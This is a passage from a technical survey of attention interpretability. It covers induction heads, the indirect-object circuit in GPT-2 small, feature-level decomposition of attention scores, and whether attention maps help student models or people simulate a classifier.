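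These results give some support to interpreting specialised heads by their attention patterns. But most of BERT's 144 heat maps show heads that the network can do without, at least when only one is removed at a time.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has two jobs, and researchers can test them separately. If $x_i$ is the vector at the position that attends and $x_j$ the vector at a position it may attend to, then, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score and the head's output are

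$$e_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices and determines which positions the head attends to. $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head adds to position $i$ from those positions. A heat map shows only the attention pattern that $W_{QK}$ produces.

### An induction head

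Induction heads continue a pattern that has appeared before. After "A B ... A", they raise the probability of B. The mechanism takes two heads in different layers:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the information that the preceding token was A.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches this information, so the head attends to B rather than to the first A.
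3. The induction head copies B, which makes B more likely as the next token.

One test repeats a sequence of random tokens, so that meaning and grammar cannot help the model predict the next token. Researchers check whether a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and whether the head's output favours that token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two heads in GPT-2 small that did both.

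In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) examined the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". They found that the responsible heads attended to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. When they removed the feature for such a name from the key at "Sally", the model predicted names typical of aunts in general. They changed only the information these heads used to decide where to attend, so the result shows that where the heads attended affected the prediction.

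The match does not have to be exact. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Its query-key part matches the vowel sound and its output-value part copies the line break, so a score for exact repetition would miss this head.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

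Wang and colleagues traced a longer computation in GPT-2 small, which should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A model can solve this task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. The researchers found 26 heads that carry out roughly these steps.

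Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching in activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Only a few late heads had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them, the name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test whether these heads also copy the name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower their probability, so an attention heat map could not distinguish them from the name movers.

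Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". By patching, they found four earlier heads that change the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John". They steer later heads away from both the name and its first position, and the position has the larger effect.

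The position information comes from even earlier heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Patching in false position information from these heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

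In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to an earlier position and as a sign that a name has appeared twice. This differs from the induction heads' usual job of predicting the next token, so someone who recognised the pattern and assumed it served that purpose would have misread it.

### Backup heads and missing parts

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup name movers, four of which already behaved much like name movers when the originals were present. They suggest that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off units, but they did not test this.

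Removing a head can make its contribution look smaller than it is, because backup heads can take over. The 5% measures how much the output depends on the name movers after the rest of the network has adjusted. Patching their direct path to the output shows that they normally contribute much more. Newer models can compensate too. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, but they needed fewer than half as many when they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads.

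Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole by replacing everything outside its 26 heads with averages, except for components such as the feed-forward layers, which they left in place. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so this score alone is not a reliable guide. A network might contain two separate circuits that do the same job, and either one would be enough to match its output.

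They therefore compared what happens when the same heads are missing from both the circuit and the full model. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model and $K$ the set of removed heads, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, tests that the smaller circuit failed. But a deliberate search found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The heads in these sets usually had no obvious common role, so the circuit still lacks something that the model can use.

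### Splitting an attention score into features

Kamath and colleagues extended Anthropic's attribution graphs, which had held attention fixed, by using sparse autoencoders to describe the vector at each position as a sum of features. If the query position has features with activations $a_m$ and vectors $u_m$, and the key position has activations $b_n$ and vectors $v_n$, the score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, b_n\, \big(u_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

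Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. If two features have activations of 2 and 3, and the bracketed expression equals 0.5 for their vectors, the pair adds 3 to the score.

For the question about when the Second World War ended, the important pairs linked features that signal the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question with features that mark an answer as correct. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on the right option and added them to a wrong one, the model's answer changed. How the model decides that 1945 is correct remains largely unexplained, because error terms obscure much of that earlier step.

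In a model answering a question about the colour of bananas, researchers found "concordance" heads, which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance" heads, which do so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question. When they replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads, attention to "banana" shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

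The method explains scores better than weights. A position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and the researchers still have to look by hand for features that make a head avoid a position. The experiments cover only a few chosen prompts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method with a similar aim, which finds small, readable parts of the space in which a head compares queries and keys.

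### Attention in a written chain of reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning produce thousands of tokens before an answer, so tracing single tokens is impractical. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences instead. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each, averaging 144 sentences per solution.

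Their main measure of a sentence's importance was its effect on the final answer, which they measured without using attention. They had the model continue 100 times from just after each sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only continuations in which the model had replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and then compared the two groups' final answers. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than those that carried out calculations.

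Some attention heads, called "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences, usually ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences. Bogdan and colleagues also note that a sentence's position in the text affects how much attention it receives.

To test whether receiver heads matter, they removed large numbers of them and compared the results with removing other heads from the same layers.

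| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 other heads made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads did more damage than removing 512 other heads, but removing the other heads still did more than half as much. The experiment is evidence that receiver heads have a special role as a group, but not that any single one does.

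Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's token probabilities changed in each later sentence. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first gives 20, then converts the number to decimal and gets the correct answer, 19. Blocking attention to the sentence that introduces this check markedly changed the probabilities in the sentences that state the conflict between the two answers and explain the mistake.

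The blocking results agreed only modestly with those from rewriting sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because rewriting a sentence also changes everything the model generates afterwards, while blocking leaves the text as it is. Blocking also puts the model in an unnatural situation, since the sentence is still there but the model can't attend to it. The resulting map is useful for forming hypotheses about a chain of reasoning, but any single link needs further testing.

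### Adding attention to function words

If attention to a kind of token helps a model retain context, increasing that attention should help more. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests this for articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to their attention scores in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, the average attention to these tokens from five tokens away rose by 16% to 24%.

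The paper reports no significant improvement for GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. For OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses at long ones roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, based on only two runs. The paper verified the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so finding no effect at long distances is less informative. It also defines "degradation" as the fall in attention weight with distance, and mentions no separate measure of behaviour for this test.

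A second experiment tested directly whether models could pick out the right name among three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. The paper argues that this contradicts the idea that fading attention limits retrieval. But attention faded faster in the LLaMA model, so its lower score is what that idea would predict. Both models also improved as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while their average attention fell. This is better evidence against the idea, but it is still uncertain because the spacing between the facts changed too.

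Another limitation of adding attention everywhere is that it changes heads with different functions in the same way, so a null result is weak evidence about whether a specific head matters. The banana experiment, by contrast, changed particular features in particular heads and had a clear effect on the answer.

### From a heat map to a tested account

A heat map of a name mover would show that it attends to "Mary". Wang and colleagues' account also explains why the head avoids "John", what it copies, and how to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers concede that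 someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

The circuit also leaves out most of what the feed-forward layers do. GPT-2 small still performed the task well when the researchers removed any one of these layers except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first. The circuit describes how heads move information about names, but it does not identify what the feed-forward layers contribute.

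A head's role on one task may also be only a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues re-examined the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, using a broad range of text, and found that none of the examples with the strongest attention were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that the head copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they could not describe this precisely enough to test it on every example.

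Another head attends to places that don't belong with the others in a text. The researchers tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had added information about Zambia at that position, which no one could have guessed from the word itself. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

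One head has three unrelated functions, including linking the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Its attention patterns and feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

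## Teaching a second model with attention

A good explanation of a model should help someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. Researchers call this simulability, and they can test it with student models instead of people. They train one student on a teacher's outputs alone and another on its outputs and explanations, then check which agrees with the teacher more often. If attention weights explain the teacher, the student trained with them should agree with it more often.

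### Hiding the explanation during the test

The measure in *Evaluating Explanations* by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) is simulation accuracy, which is fidelity under another name. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_S$ a student trained on outputs alone and $f_{S,E}$ a student that also saw explanations, the value of the explanations is

$$\Pr_x\big[f_{S,E}(x) = f_T(x)\big] - \Pr_x\big[f_S(x) = f_T(x)\big]$$

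The student sees explanations only during training, because at test time they could reveal the answer. For example, a method might highlight the first tenth of a film review whenever the classifier calls it positive, and the next tenth whenever it calls it negative. A student that saw these highlights at test time could get every answer right without learning anything about how the classifier judges reviews. According to Pruthi and colleagues, such highlights would get a perfect score in an earlier evaluation by Treviso and Martins.

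They also restricted explanations to a form that people can read. Otherwise the best explanation would be a list of all the teacher's weights, which a student could copy.

### Which highlights helped

The teacher was a version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, each highlighting the 10% of tokens it ranked highest. The methods disagreed widely. For example, attention and LIME shared only 15% of their highlighted tokens, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

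Some students learned by shifting their attention towards the highlighted tokens. Others learned by predicting which tokens the method had highlighted, which also works for students without attention. The table gives simulation accuracy for BERT students trained the first way and recurrent students without attention trained the second way.

| Highlights | BERT, 1,000 examples | BERT, 2,000 examples | Recurrent, 4,000 examples | Recurrent, 8,000 examples |
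|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Position gives away the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention ranked first for the BERT students and first or nearly first for the recurrent ones. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, also did well. Attention also helped students that had no attention mechanism, so its success does not depend on students copying it into their own attention.

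Attention's largest gain was 7.0 points, for the recurrent student trained with 4,000 examples. Random highlights raised the same student's score by 4.7 points, though that gain was not statistically significant. Attention's gain is only 2.3 points when measured against random highlights, which are a better baseline than no highlights because they also give the student an extra task during training.

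The results also differ from those of removal tests. On the same teacher, LIME ranked first when Pruthi and colleagues removed the highlighted words or kept only those words, but it barely helped the BERT students. The words that most affect a teacher's output are therefore not always the most useful ones to show a student. Pruthi and colleagues think removal tests favour LIME because it fits its simple model to texts with missing words.

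Explanations also help the student less when it has more training examples. In question answering, explanations that matched phrases in the question with phrases in the passage improved the student's F1 by 7.9 points with 250 examples, by 2.9 with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000.

### Explanations optimised for teaching

If a student's progress can measure an explanation, it can also be used to improve one. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, learned which of a transformer's attention heads to show the student. Their explanation is

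$$e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h s^h\Big)$$

where $s^h$ lists the average score that head $h$ gives each input element before its own softmax. The head weights $\lambda_h$ are non-negative and sum to one, and the method sets many of them to exactly zero.

Training alternates between two steps while the teacher stays fixed. First, the student adjusts its parameters to match the teacher's outputs and explanations. Then the procedure tests the student on other inputs without explanations and changes the head weights in the direction that would have improved the student's agreement with the teacher.

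The first two rows below give simulation accuracy, and the third gives the correlation between the student's and teacher's ratings of machine translations. All results are for the smallest training sets.

| Task | No explanations | Average of all heads | Average of last layer's heads | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 examples | 81.7% | 83.0% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100), 2,250 examples | 81.2% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
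| Translation quality, 2,100 examples | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.749 | 0.816 |

Learned weights were much better than a plain average of all heads on film reviews, but only slightly better on the other tasks. With 9,000 photographs, the two performed almost equally well.

Only a small subset of heads received any weight, and the layers they came from varied with the task. In the translation task with 4,200 examples, the correlation was 0.863 with sparse weights but 0.744 when every head had to receive some weight, which is worse than the 0.772 without explanations.

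The procedure selects heads because they help a student learn. Fernandes and colleagues did not report removing those heads from the teacher to test whether its predictions depend on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which heads help a student learn, but much weaker evidence about which heads the teacher needs.

The comparison with gradient-based explanations was also uneven, because student models always had to match the explanations using their own attention. Fernandes and colleagues found that the learned explanations agreed better with the words people had marked as reasons, but this agreement only measures how plausible the explanations seem to people. They advise caution about judging explanations by simulability alone.

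### Students that copy attention maps

Other researchers have trained students to copy a teacher's maps to make the students more accurate. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) did this for convolutional networks, which have no attention weights. For a layer with $C$ channels, where channel $i$ is a grid of activations $A_i$, they used the map

$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i|^2$$

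This map shows where the units are strongly active, whether or not later layers use those activations. Training penalises differences between the student's and teacher's maps, after scaling both to the same overall size.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copying the maps reduced one student's error rate from 8.77% to 7.93%. Using ordinary distillation with soft targets instead reduced it to 7.41%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, copying the maps reduced another student's error rate from 30.4% to 29.3%. Its teacher's error rate was 26.1%.

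A student can improve by copying a teacher's maps even if the maps don't show what the teacher relied on. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also trained a student to copy the teacher's gradient maps, which show how sensitive the teacher is to each pixel. This reduced the student's error rate from 13.5% to 12.1%. Two methods without a teacher also reduced the error rate. Keeping the student's own gradients small gave 12.5%, and requiring the gradient maps of an image and its mirror image to match gave 11.8%. Much of the gain from copying gradient maps could therefore come from making the student's training more stable or regular.

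Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, transferred actual attention weights. The teacher had learned to fill in missing parts of images, and the student was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In one version, the teacher ran alongside the student and supplied all the student's attention weights, while the student learned everything else from scratch. In the other, the student learned to produce similar weights itself.

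| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Student uses the teacher's attention weights | 85.1% |
| Student learns to match the attention weights | 85.7% |
| Starting from all the teacher's parameters | 85.7% |

The attention patterns alone therefore recovered most or all of the benefit of the teacher's earlier training. The patterns had to be learned, since using an untrained teacher's weights reduced accuracy to 72.7%. Transfer worked less well when the images differed from those the teacher had trained on. On one set of plant and animal photographs, accuracy was 49.7% when training from scratch, 69.3% after matching attention and 75.9% when starting from all the teacher's parameters.

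This is strong evidence that attention patterns contain useful information, but the student used them differently from the network that had started from all the teacher's parameters. Li and colleagues found that the two networks' internal representations were about as different as if the student had been trained independently. Averaging the two networks' predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made partly different mistakes. These networks computed different things from similar attention, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter had shown that networks can give similar outputs with different attention.

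The result also has exceptions. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 families of vision transformers. With four of the families, transfer made the student worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. The largest drop came from copying the parameters used to compute attention, whereas Li and colleagues copied the attention weights themselves. But transfer from these four families also failed when the student learned to match the attention weights.

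The failing teachers had components that the standard student lacked, such as extra scaling or normalisation steps. Adding these components to the student, without their trained values, made transfer work for all four families. Without the components, the students that Qin and colleagues examined could not match their teachers' attention in the last three layers, so transfer failed partly because the students had not fully learned the patterns.

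How well a teacher's attention maps located the main object did not predict how well its attention transferred to the student. The localization score was 51.6% for one teacher whose attention transferred well and 69.8% for one whose attention did not. A map that looks sensible to a person may therefore help another network less than one that doesn't.

### An interpreter trained alongside the classifier

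Distillation can also produce a student whose attention serves as the explanation. *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (2023) describes IA-ViT, which jointly trains a feature extractor, a predictor that classifies the image, and an interpreter that learns to mimic the predictor. The interpreter has a single attention head, so it produces one attention map, and there is no need to combine maps from different heads or layers.

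The paper calls this explanation faithful because the interpreter simulates the predictor. As with a distilled tree, this assumes that models with matching outputs produce them for the same reasons. The interpreter's attention shows which of the extracted vectors it combined, but the predictor may combine them differently. In a transformer, those vectors also already contain a mix of information from different parts of the image.

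Mondal and Jagtap report that IA-ViT did significantly better than post-hoc methods on removal and insertion tests with small photographs and faces. These results are more relevant evidence than the interpreter's agreement with the predictor, provided that the tests measured changes in the predictor's output and, as with CAMAL, that the post-hoc maps explained the same network.

### People as students

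The benefit of attention is less clear for people than for networks. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 60 film reviews each. For 40 of the reviews, the workers saw the classifier's prediction along with highlights chosen by attention, by LIME or at random. They then guessed the classifier's predictions for the other 20, which had no highlights.

Workers who had seen attention highlights were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random highlights. None of the differences were statistically significant. With about ten workers per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group without highlights.

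Pruthi and colleagues describe two earlier studies with similarly inconclusive results. Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images. Hase and Bansal studied classifiers of text and tables, but showed people only 16 or 32 examples before the test. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that a few fixed examples are not enough, and suggest letting people test their guesses about a model on their own inputs.

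A distilled tree needs a different test. It stays the same for every input, so people can keep it during the test without it giving away particular answers. Anyone who follows it correctly will predict the teacher's output as often as the tree does, which for Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits is at most 97.55% of the time. But someone who ignored the tree and read every digit correctly would match the teacher 99.21% of the time, because that is the teacher's accuracy. On such a task, overall simulation accuracy would make the tree look useless even if it explained some of the teacher's mistakes.

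### Learning the task or learning the model

The same problem affects tests in which the student is a network. An explanation can raise the student's agreement with an accurate teacher simply by helping the student do the task well. When Pruthi and colleagues trained students on sentiment labels and highlights provided by people, the highlights raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 examples, even though they didn't explain any network.

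The BERT teacher was 93.5% accurate, so a student that judged every review correctly would agree with it 93.5% of the time. A student can agree more often only by sharing some of the teacher's mistakes. The recurrent students never reached 93.5% agreement, so all of their improvement could have come from learning about sentiment. The best BERT student with attention highlights reached 96.6%, so it must have shared the teacher's mistake on at least 3.1% of reviews, nearly half of all the teacher's mistakes. The corresponding student without highlights reached 94.9%, so it had also copied some mistakes.

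Researchers could measure this directly by scoring the teacher's mistakes separately. The crowdworker study partly addressed this by using reviews selected so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. This does not fully solve the problem, because people may misjudge the same confusing reviews for their own reasons.

Another test would be to train the student on one teacher's outputs with explanations from a different, equally accurate model. If those explanations helped the student as much as the teacher's own, they would probably be conveying information about the task rather than about the teacher. Explanations specific to the teacher should help more, especially on inputs where the two models disagree.

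Even then, an explanation's faithfulness and its usefulness to a student do not imply each other. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's guided simple model, attention can correctly identify a vector that the classifier used, even though a student learns nothing from the word at that position.

Researchers could separate these possibilities more clearly by planting a shortcut in the classifier. They could train it to treat a particular film title as a sign of a bad review, then check that changing the title changes its prediction. Next, they could test students on favourable reviews of that film. An explanation that highlighted "waste" in the training reviews might teach a student about sentiment, but only one that highlighted the title should help it predict that the classifier will mistake these favourable reviews for bad ones.
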